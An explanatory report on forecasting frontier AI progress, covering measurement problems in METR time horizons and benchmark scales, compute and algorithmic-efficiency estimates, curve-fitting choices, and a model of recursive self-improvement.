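*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) offers some evidence on how much the choice of measure matters in practice. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but decided that the data couldn't support it. The resulting preprint audits 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, using evidence up to 12 August 2026.

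One of its tests compares the two versions of METR's task suite. Costa took the seven models with horizons on both versions and fitted a line to the logarithms of the new values against those of the old. If the new suite had made every horizon longer or shorter by the same factor, the slope would be 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 207 days would become about 172 days without any change in the models. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, were 4.7 doublings apart on the original suite and are 5.9 apart on the new one, Time Horizon 1.1.

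Seven models aren't many, and the interval only just excludes 1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, so some of the stretching could be noise. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 models measured on both versions, more than twice the 14 that METR re-estimated. Still, joining old and new horizons into one series could give a misleading slope.

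Costa also used six models with scores on both tests to compare MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more demanding reasoning. The slope between the two sets of scores depended on how Costa expressed them.

| How the scores enter the comparison | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds, as in the ECI | 0.976 |
| Probit, a similar S-shaped curve | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
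| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the log-odds scale, models gained about as much on one test as on the other. In plain percentages they gained 31% more on the new test, and measured by the logarithm of the score they gained nearly twice as much. How fast models seem to have improved on the new test therefore depends heavily on the scale, even though the twelve scores are the same. The log-odds result is mildly reassuring for the ECI, because we would expect similar gains if the logistic curve suited both tests. But its confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so a sizeable mismatch is still possible.

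The audit also shows that 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements in Costa's record, or 73%, come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. The evidence is arguably even more concentrated than that. The record has METR horizons for 26 systems at both the 50% and 80% levels, which would account for all 52 measurements, and METR reads both of a system's horizons off the same fitted curve. But Costa selected systems for a study of compute and time horizons, so METR's share of all published AI measurements must be much smaller. The ECI draws on many more tests, which is an advantage if METR's tasks are unusual in some way.

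The project failed mainly because only seven of the 62 systems have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. Developers of closed models have mostly stopped disclosing compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. These gaps depend on what companies choose to publish and what METR chooses to test, so the seven systems can't be assumed to represent the rest. A chart of their time horizons against training compute can't show whether extra computing power, better algorithms or something else produced the gains, even if the trend looks smooth.

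## Measuring what goes in: compute, algorithms and money

Capability trends only show how fast AI has improved. To learn what further improvement would require, researchers track how much computing power developers use, how efficiently they use it, and how much they spend on it.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

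*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold (5 × 3). A developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP last year and 5 × 10²⁶ this year would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁷ to get this year's result with last year's methods.

Estimates of the efficiency gain run from 3 to 60 times a year, and the total depends heavily on which one a forecaster picks.

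| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year, if compute grows fivefold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 93 days |
| 6× | 30× | 74 days |
| 16× | 80× | 58 days |
| 60× | 300× | 44 days |

The uncertainty about compute matters much less. If efficiency triples, a four- to sixfold increase in compute becomes a 12- to 18-fold increase in effective compute.

### Where the efficiency figures come from

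The most cited estimate of the efficiency gain, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study led by Epoch AI's Anson Ho. The study covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only *pre-training*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers fitted an equation linking a model's performance to its size, training data and release date, then estimated the efficiency gain from the effect of the release date.

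Ho has since pointed out, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the equation assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, though a later study by Whitfill and two colleagues also found threefold growth.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who used the ability scores behind the ECI and the equation

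C = k·ln(F) + b.

C is a model's ability, F is its training compute and b represents the quality of its algorithms. To find k, the effect of compute alone, they needed models built in the same way with different amounts of compute. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

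e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Nobody observes b directly. It is the ability left over after subtracting compute's contribution, so a smaller k means a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies about fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. With error ranges included, the estimates for the three model families run from no gain to fiftyfold.

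The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that record fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

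The results for single levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, according to the full version of the post. The highest figure comes from six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25, while the median stays at 16, so the median seems much safer to use. Ho gives a more extreme example of how short intervals can distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

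A commenter suspected that Scher's figures were high because they included Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that used a lot of compute. Scher still got 16 and 44 after leaving both out, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter also raised an objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that developers may have tuned the later models more closely to the benchmarks. That would make it look as though the same ability had come to need less compute.

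Scher also differs from the other two studies in measuring what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Followers have an advantage because they can train on the output of the leader's model, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. A catch-up rate is therefore the right figure for estimating when a small group could train a model as dangerous as today's best, but it probably overstates how fast better methods advance the frontier.

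*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year. The researchers then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out falling hardware costs, which left a fall of about threefold a year. Ho's 2024 study also found about threefold, but this agreement supports the figure less than it appears to, because Gundlach's estimate is for running models and Ho's is for training them.

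Multiplying 5 by 3 also assumes that the two gains are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If better designs bring larger gains at larger scale, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from growing compute, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing. But the experiments only went up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the result to 10²³.

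Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the gain is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he suggested that his guess could easily change. A tenfold gain would make effective compute grow 50-fold a year. The familiar figure of 15-fold is defensible, but towards the low end of the current evidence.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

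Inputs are more useful than benchmark trends for judging whether a trend can last, because companies have to plan inputs years ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Most data centers of that size due to open by late 2028 must therefore already be planned or under construction.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the chip supply grows at this rate, training compute can grow fivefold a year only if training runs use a rising share of the chips or last longer.

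Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15 to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years, and their growth would soon be limited to that of the total.

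Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036, and Epoch considers runs longer than a year unlikely. If the fivefold annual growth in training compute includes that factor of 1.4, it will fall to about 3.6-fold once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

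**Sites and power.** AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a doubling about every 11 months, so the record is about to grow more slowly unless another site reaches that capacity sooner.

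AI companies are still short of compute despite heavy spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to the same page, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

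In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing. So far lenders seem willing. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), also from Epoch, traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers and chips, for a program announced when the company had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. It concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

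The loan terms suggest some caution. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip debt, which is repaid first and which the chip supplier Broadcom partly guarantees. They wanted 8.5% on a smaller part with neither protection. Google plays a similar role for the data centers. Both companies profit from the deployments they support, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both the borrower and its guarantors. One company's success in a boom is also weak evidence of how lenders would behave in a downturn.

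None of these limits looks likely to stop growth in 2027, but fourfold annual growth in compute would be much harder to sustain after that. Chips improve by about 49% a year in performance per dollar, so once the leading developers have absorbed the spare supply, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from Epoch's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029, or more than 6% of today's world output. Epoch thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise compute would still grow, but more slowly, because developers could keep adding chips with a flat budget.

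### GPT-5 and the compute that nobody counted

Each generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 used around a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch estimates that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Yet GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5 by about a year of frontier progress on Ho and colleagues' scale, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

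Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to *post-training*, the stage after pre-training. Developers had usually spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. From September 2024 they used reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. This cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In Epoch's illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

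OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the data and the compute for experiments, and was short of time because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers were waiting for a GPT-5.

The saving was partly a one-off. One estimate is that developers multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training further would take about as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for GPT-6 Astra's training compute to check this against.

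Total spending would have been a better guide than the usual measure, the compute used in the final training run. That measure leaves out experiments and the compute used to generate training data with a larger model. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

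Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by working longer, so two models with identical training compute may perform very differently. Chip counts are also an incomplete measure. Epoch found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because agents also depend on memory and on how fast chips communicate.

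GPT-5 had more *effective* compute than GPT-4.5, since better methods made up for the smaller run. This doesn't help a forecaster much, because the only way to know how much the methods had improved was to test the finished model, which would already show the results the forecaster was trying to predict.

### From effective compute to a dangerous ability

Even with a perfect record of inputs, forecasters would have to convert them into abilities, and no known law does this. They can chain rough correlations together. With k at 0.168, ten times the effective compute adds 0.39 units of ability, which corresponds to about two doublings of METR's time horizon. The Llama 3.1 value of k gives about one and a half doublings, and the Llama 2 value gives nearly two and a half. All three estimates are based on twelve Llama models that were far behind the frontier by 2026. They also only estimate growth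 in the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured in hours, which isn't a danger threshold.

A claim that AI progress follows compute needs to specify the kind of progress, because the choice of output can change the answer a great deal. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares decades of growth in computing with several measures of AI research. Computing resources doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled every ten years and an index of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three. In the paper's model, which also includes the number of researchers, output rises with the 0.2 power of compute, so ten times the compute yields only about 1.6 times the output if the number of researchers stays the same. This result describes the research field as a whole, not the ability of a single model,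 so it doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues.

Costa's audit showed that developers of most closed models no longer publish their training compute. The largest known training run in Epoch's data is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 predates GPT-5. Epoch acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend may have changed since then without anyone outside the companies being able to tell.

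Forecasters have even less data on dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for either model. Nobody outside the company can work out how much more compute Astra used, let alone how much the next such step will take.

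## Fitting the trend and testing whether it has sped up

Because there is no reliable way to predict ability from computing power, most forecasters fit a curve directly to capability scores and extend it. They have to decide which models to include, what date to start from, what shape of curve to use and how to judge the fit. Careful analysts make these choices differently, and changing the start date alone can cut the estimated doubling time by more than half.

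### Which models to include

METR and Epoch AI have usually fitted their trends to record-setters, the models that scored higher than every model before them. This suits questions about danger, because the most capable model will be the first to cross a threshold, but it leaves few points to fit. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, the suite had only 11 record-setters.

Models that set records also tend to be ones whose measurements came out high by luck, while a good model can be left out of the series because its measurement came out low. This raises the line, and raises it more at the recent end, where measurement errors are much larger, so the line is probably a little too steep. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

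The main alternative is to include every major release. In a study of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI tried this with the numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants. It also tried assigning a value to every day, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line version keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

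One company's trend can differ from the frontier's. Naam points out that Anthropic's public results sped up partly because the company was catching up with its competitors. Including unreleased models can also change the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post, notes that the public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raises the company's estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. But internal models enter the series months earlier than they would if analysts waited for their public release, so adding them only at the recent end makes the line steeper than it should be.

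### Where to start the line

Two models are enough to calculate a doubling time. In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, has one of 320 minutes. That is log2(320/60), or 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time is 113 days. GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, so starting from it instead gives 0.58 doublings in 109 days, or a doubling time of 188 days.

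The second figure is close to worthless because errors of 20%, which are small for these measurements, would change it greatly. If GPT-5's true horizon were 20% lower and Opus 4.5's 20% higher, the doubling time would be 94 days. If the errors went the other way, there would have been no growth.

Fitting a line to many models reduces this problem. METR regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the release date and converts the slope into a doubling time. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

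| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using original values for models before 2023 | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the window used for the fit than on the suite. Changing the suite shortens it from 109 to 89 days when the fit starts in 2024. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens it from 196 to 89 days.

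Part of the reason is a lull in 2023. On the newer suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. The doubling time to Opus 4.5 is 151 days if measured from the March version and 116 days if measured from the November one. A trend line that starts at the end of a lull will be steep, so the 89-day figure may exaggerate the lasting pace. The 196-day figure, however, doesn't show the recent pace.

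METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. It is longer than METR's January figure for models since 2024 but shorter than its January figure for models since 2023, so whether progress has slowed or sped up depends on which comparison is right. The tasks have also changed, which complicates either comparison.

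Press accounts can easily leave out the period a trend was fitted to. Newsroom America says the original plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling every four months, but it actually showed one about every seven. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like a slight speed-up compared with four months, but compared with seven it looks like progress has become nearly twice as fast.

The same problem affects claims about a single company. According to Infobae, METR's report on Anthropic found that the company's progress since October 2025 had been nearly twice as fast as before, but warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much progress has sped up.

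### Epoch's test of eight curves

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data at least as well as a simple one. A quadratic, for instance, can match any straight line by setting its squared term to zero. An analyst can check whether the extra flexibility captures a real pattern by *backtesting* the curve, which means fitting it to data up to a past date and scoring its predictions against later data.

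Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from several benchmarks with item response theory
- a similar index based on the second version of WeirdML

It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

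| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A possible jump and a new pace for reasoning models |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two with different slopes | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
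| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising pace, with p controlling how sharply |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at date t₀ |

Epoch took the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line through the logarithms means that the horizons, in hours, grow exponentially. An exponential curve through them means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

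The backtest used an *expanding window*. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted all the later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, until it ran out of data. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, in September 2024 for mathematics and in January 2025 for WeirdML.

Epoch scored the predictions by their root mean square error, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large errors count heavily. It calculated this for the next data point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main test in advance. Epoch also removed observations to see whether a different curve would then predict best. It added a curve to the set of best performers if that curve predicted better than the overall best one in at least 5% of these trials.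 Epoch calls this technique approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. If the horizons of non-reasoning models doubled every nine months, those of reasoning models would double every three to four and a half months.

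Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike in the work that developers have recently trained them to do. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the rate of improvement.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch therefore warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The measures also overlap, because the ECI includes coding benchmarks, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be.

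The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have drawn the second line. The split describes the past well but can't predict the next change. Its timing also only roughly matches the data, since the ECI sped up in early 2024, months before o1-preview, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Epoch acknowledges that "reasoning" is shorthand for several changes that came close together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. Several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't settle on an exact growth rate.

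*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months and predicted that it would return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. It argued that by then reinforcement learning would take up too much of developers' computing budgets to keep growing so fast. No measurements through September 2026 show this slowdown. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, GPT-6 Astra's would be about 13 hours, but its reported horizon is about 40 hours. The two models were measured on different task suites, but the change of suite would have to triple Astra's measured horizon to explain the whole gap.

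A commenter on the post noticed that growth in the 80% horizon seemed to have slowed already, after OpenAI's o3. METR's original figures partly support this. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. Any real slowdown was probably brief, since Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. METR's fitting mistake, which tended to make 80% horizons too short, may also have contributed to the apparent slowdown.

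### The case for an S-curve

Epoch didn't test any curve that levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that one fits METR's data. Their S-curve is

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. Growth in minutes per month is fastest at the turning point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows from then on. METR had also tried an S-curve and found a turning point far in the future. With 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, Ge and colleagues found one in the past, on 6 June 2025.

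We can estimate the ceiling this implies. On METR's original suite, o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, has a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore pass through about 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data and scored 289 minutes on the same suite. Its confidence interval starts at 110 minutes, so this result alone wouldn't rule out their S-curve. But the interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. The newer suite gives recent models longer horizons, by as much as 55% for GPT-5. Even raising the curve's ceiling by 55% would bring it only to about five hours, so the S-curve as they fitted it is wrong.

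It looked so good partly because they minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at twice the measured 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's at 10% above the measured 138 minutes. In minutes, the squared errors are 29 and 190, so the miss on GPT-5 counts more than six times as much. On the logarithmic scale, the miss on GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much as the one on GPT-5. Minimising errors in minutes therefore produces a curve that fits the last few models closely but is barely affected by the years of growth before them.

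Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a system's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve. They put the turning point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They report a squared error of 204 for this model and 340 for METR's exponential curve, but concede that the comparison isn't fair, since their model has more parameters and they fitted it differently.

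The paper's own results show that such comparisons mean little. A version of the two-part model with exponential parts has an error of 2,875, even though it could almost exactly copy METR's curve by shrinking the reasoning boost to nearly nothing. The method of fitting must have caused most of the difference in error between this version and METR's curve.

The mathematics behind the two-part model is more persuasive than its fit to the data. When several factors multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add. If one factor levels off as another takes off, the product can keep growing exponentially for years, even though each factor follows an S-curve. On this view, METR's straight line reflects a series of breakthroughs and will bend once they stop.

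The two-part forecast stays close to METR's old line until about July 2026 and then levels off. Continuing that line from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six and a half hours in July. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours by February, so both forecasts were probably too low before they diverged. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, calculated that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Astra's reported horizon is about twice that.

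This doesn't rule out a plateau, because anyone can refit an S-curve to the new data and get a later turning point. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they accept that exponential growth may continue. But without a reliable date for the turning point, their hypothesis is compatible with almost any result over the next few years.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a rule of thumb for when nobody understands why a trend exists. The median guess for how much longer it will last is the time since it last changed. This assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted a years so far, the chance that it lasts at least r more is

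a/(a + r).

By September 2026 the trend for reasoning models was two years old. The rule gives it an even chance of lasting until September 2028 and a one-in-three chance of lasting until September 2030. If the trend is treated as unbroken since GPT-2 in 2019, the median end date moves to 2034, so the result depends on which start date is chosen. The rule also leaves out what researchers know about chips, money and data, so it is better used to check a forecast than to replace one.

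### Why different curves fit the same data

The table compares three hypothetical curves that have the same time horizon today and the same current growth rate, tenfold a year. One is an exponential, one is an S-curve with a ceiling at 100 times today's level, and one is a hyperbola-like curve that becomes infinite in five years. Each horizon is shown as a multiple of today's.

| Curve | Two years ago | One year ago | In one year | In two years | In four years |
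|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 0.0096 | 0.099 | 9.4 | 51 | 99 |
| Exponential | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hyperbola-like | 0.021 | 0.123 | 13 | 358 | over 100 million |

A year ago the three curves were within about 25% of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in almost any single horizon. Two years ago the S-curve and the exponential differed by under 4%, and the third curve was about twice as high, a gap that measurement error could still hide. Four years from now, the S-curve will have levelled off at its ceiling, and the third curve will be a million times higher.

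The S-curve is especially hard to detect because its ceiling has almost no effect until the curve gets near it. When an exponential reaches 10% of the ceiling, the matching S-curve is only 9% lower. When the exponential reaches the ceiling, the S-curve is 50% lower, or one doubling behind. Better statistics can't help much, since the data that would distinguish the curves don't exist yet. Forecasters have to rely mostly on knowledge of what drives progress, and the records of chips, algorithms and spending leave plenty of room for disagreement.

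### Hyperbolas and singularity dates

The forum post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* fits METR's horizons with a curve equivalent to

H = C/(t_S − t)^q.

As the date t approaches t_S, the denominator shrinks toward zero and the time horizon H grows without limit. The post calls t_S the time of the singularity and compares the curve to the growth of the human population until 1960, for which q was 1. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than ...*, claims that the post contains a serious error and that an exponential fits better.

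Whichever is right about the fit, the singularity comes from the formula. Unlike an exponential, this curve always becomes infinite on some date, so fitting it will always produce a date for the singularity, just as fitting an S-curve will always produce a ceiling.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from 2026, demonstrates this well. It fits hyperbolas to five series: MMLU scores, the number of tokens a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour, and the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot. When all five had to share a singularity date, the best date was always infinitely far away. This is because

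1/(t_S − t) = (1/t_S)·(1 + t/t_S + (t/t_S)² + …),

and if t_S is very large, only the first two terms matter, which make a straight line. The computer therefore picked the latest date it was allowed to consider.

The author then looked for series that fitted best with a date in the foreseeable future. Only the series on papers did, and its date was a Tuesday in 2034. The Copilot series had two points, which a hyperbola with two free parameters fits perfectly whatever the date. When a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, correcting them didn't change the result at all, because the date came only from the papers series. That series measures how much researchers write about AI and contains no information about what AI can do.

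*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* calls it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to any faster-than-exponential fit of METR's 50% horizons. This 5% cap looks rather strict given Epoch's backtest, in which several such curves predicted well. But Epoch's main test covered predictions only six months ahead, where the third curve in the example above is just 6% higher than the exponential, so a good score is very weak evidence for a singularity five years away. Anyone given such a date can ask for the fit to be repeated with a later limit on the search, because a date that moves with the limit didn't come from the data.

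## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI progress keeps accelerating, the most plausible cause is AI itself. AI systems would build better AI systems, which would then do the same faster. Good's intelligence explosion was a loop of this kind, now usually called *recursive self-improvement*. If such a loop is running, forecasts that extend past rates will give dates that are too late. Suppose a threshold is 30 points above today's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, the best models would reach it in two years. If AI has doubled that pace, they would take one year, or less if faster progress keeps speeding up the research.

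To establish that AI is speeding up its own development, a forecaster has to know whether progress has sped up, whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and whether AI caused the speedup. A speedup caused by a burst of hiring would have quite different consequences.

### The feedback loop and r

In the usual model, better AI systems do more research, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers find the easy ones first. The balance between these two effects depends on r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data.

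Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good gets through twice as much research each month. Doubling it again requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a doubling that takes six months.

| r | Change in time per doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
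|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer each time | 8.1 months | 19.7 months |
| 1 | none | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter each time | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly. When r is 1.5, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 29 months. The resulting curve is a hyperbola, like the ones people have fitted to METR's time horizons. In reality, something would run out before the doublings became infinite, but this model at least gives a reason for the curve to bend, and researchers can try to measure r.

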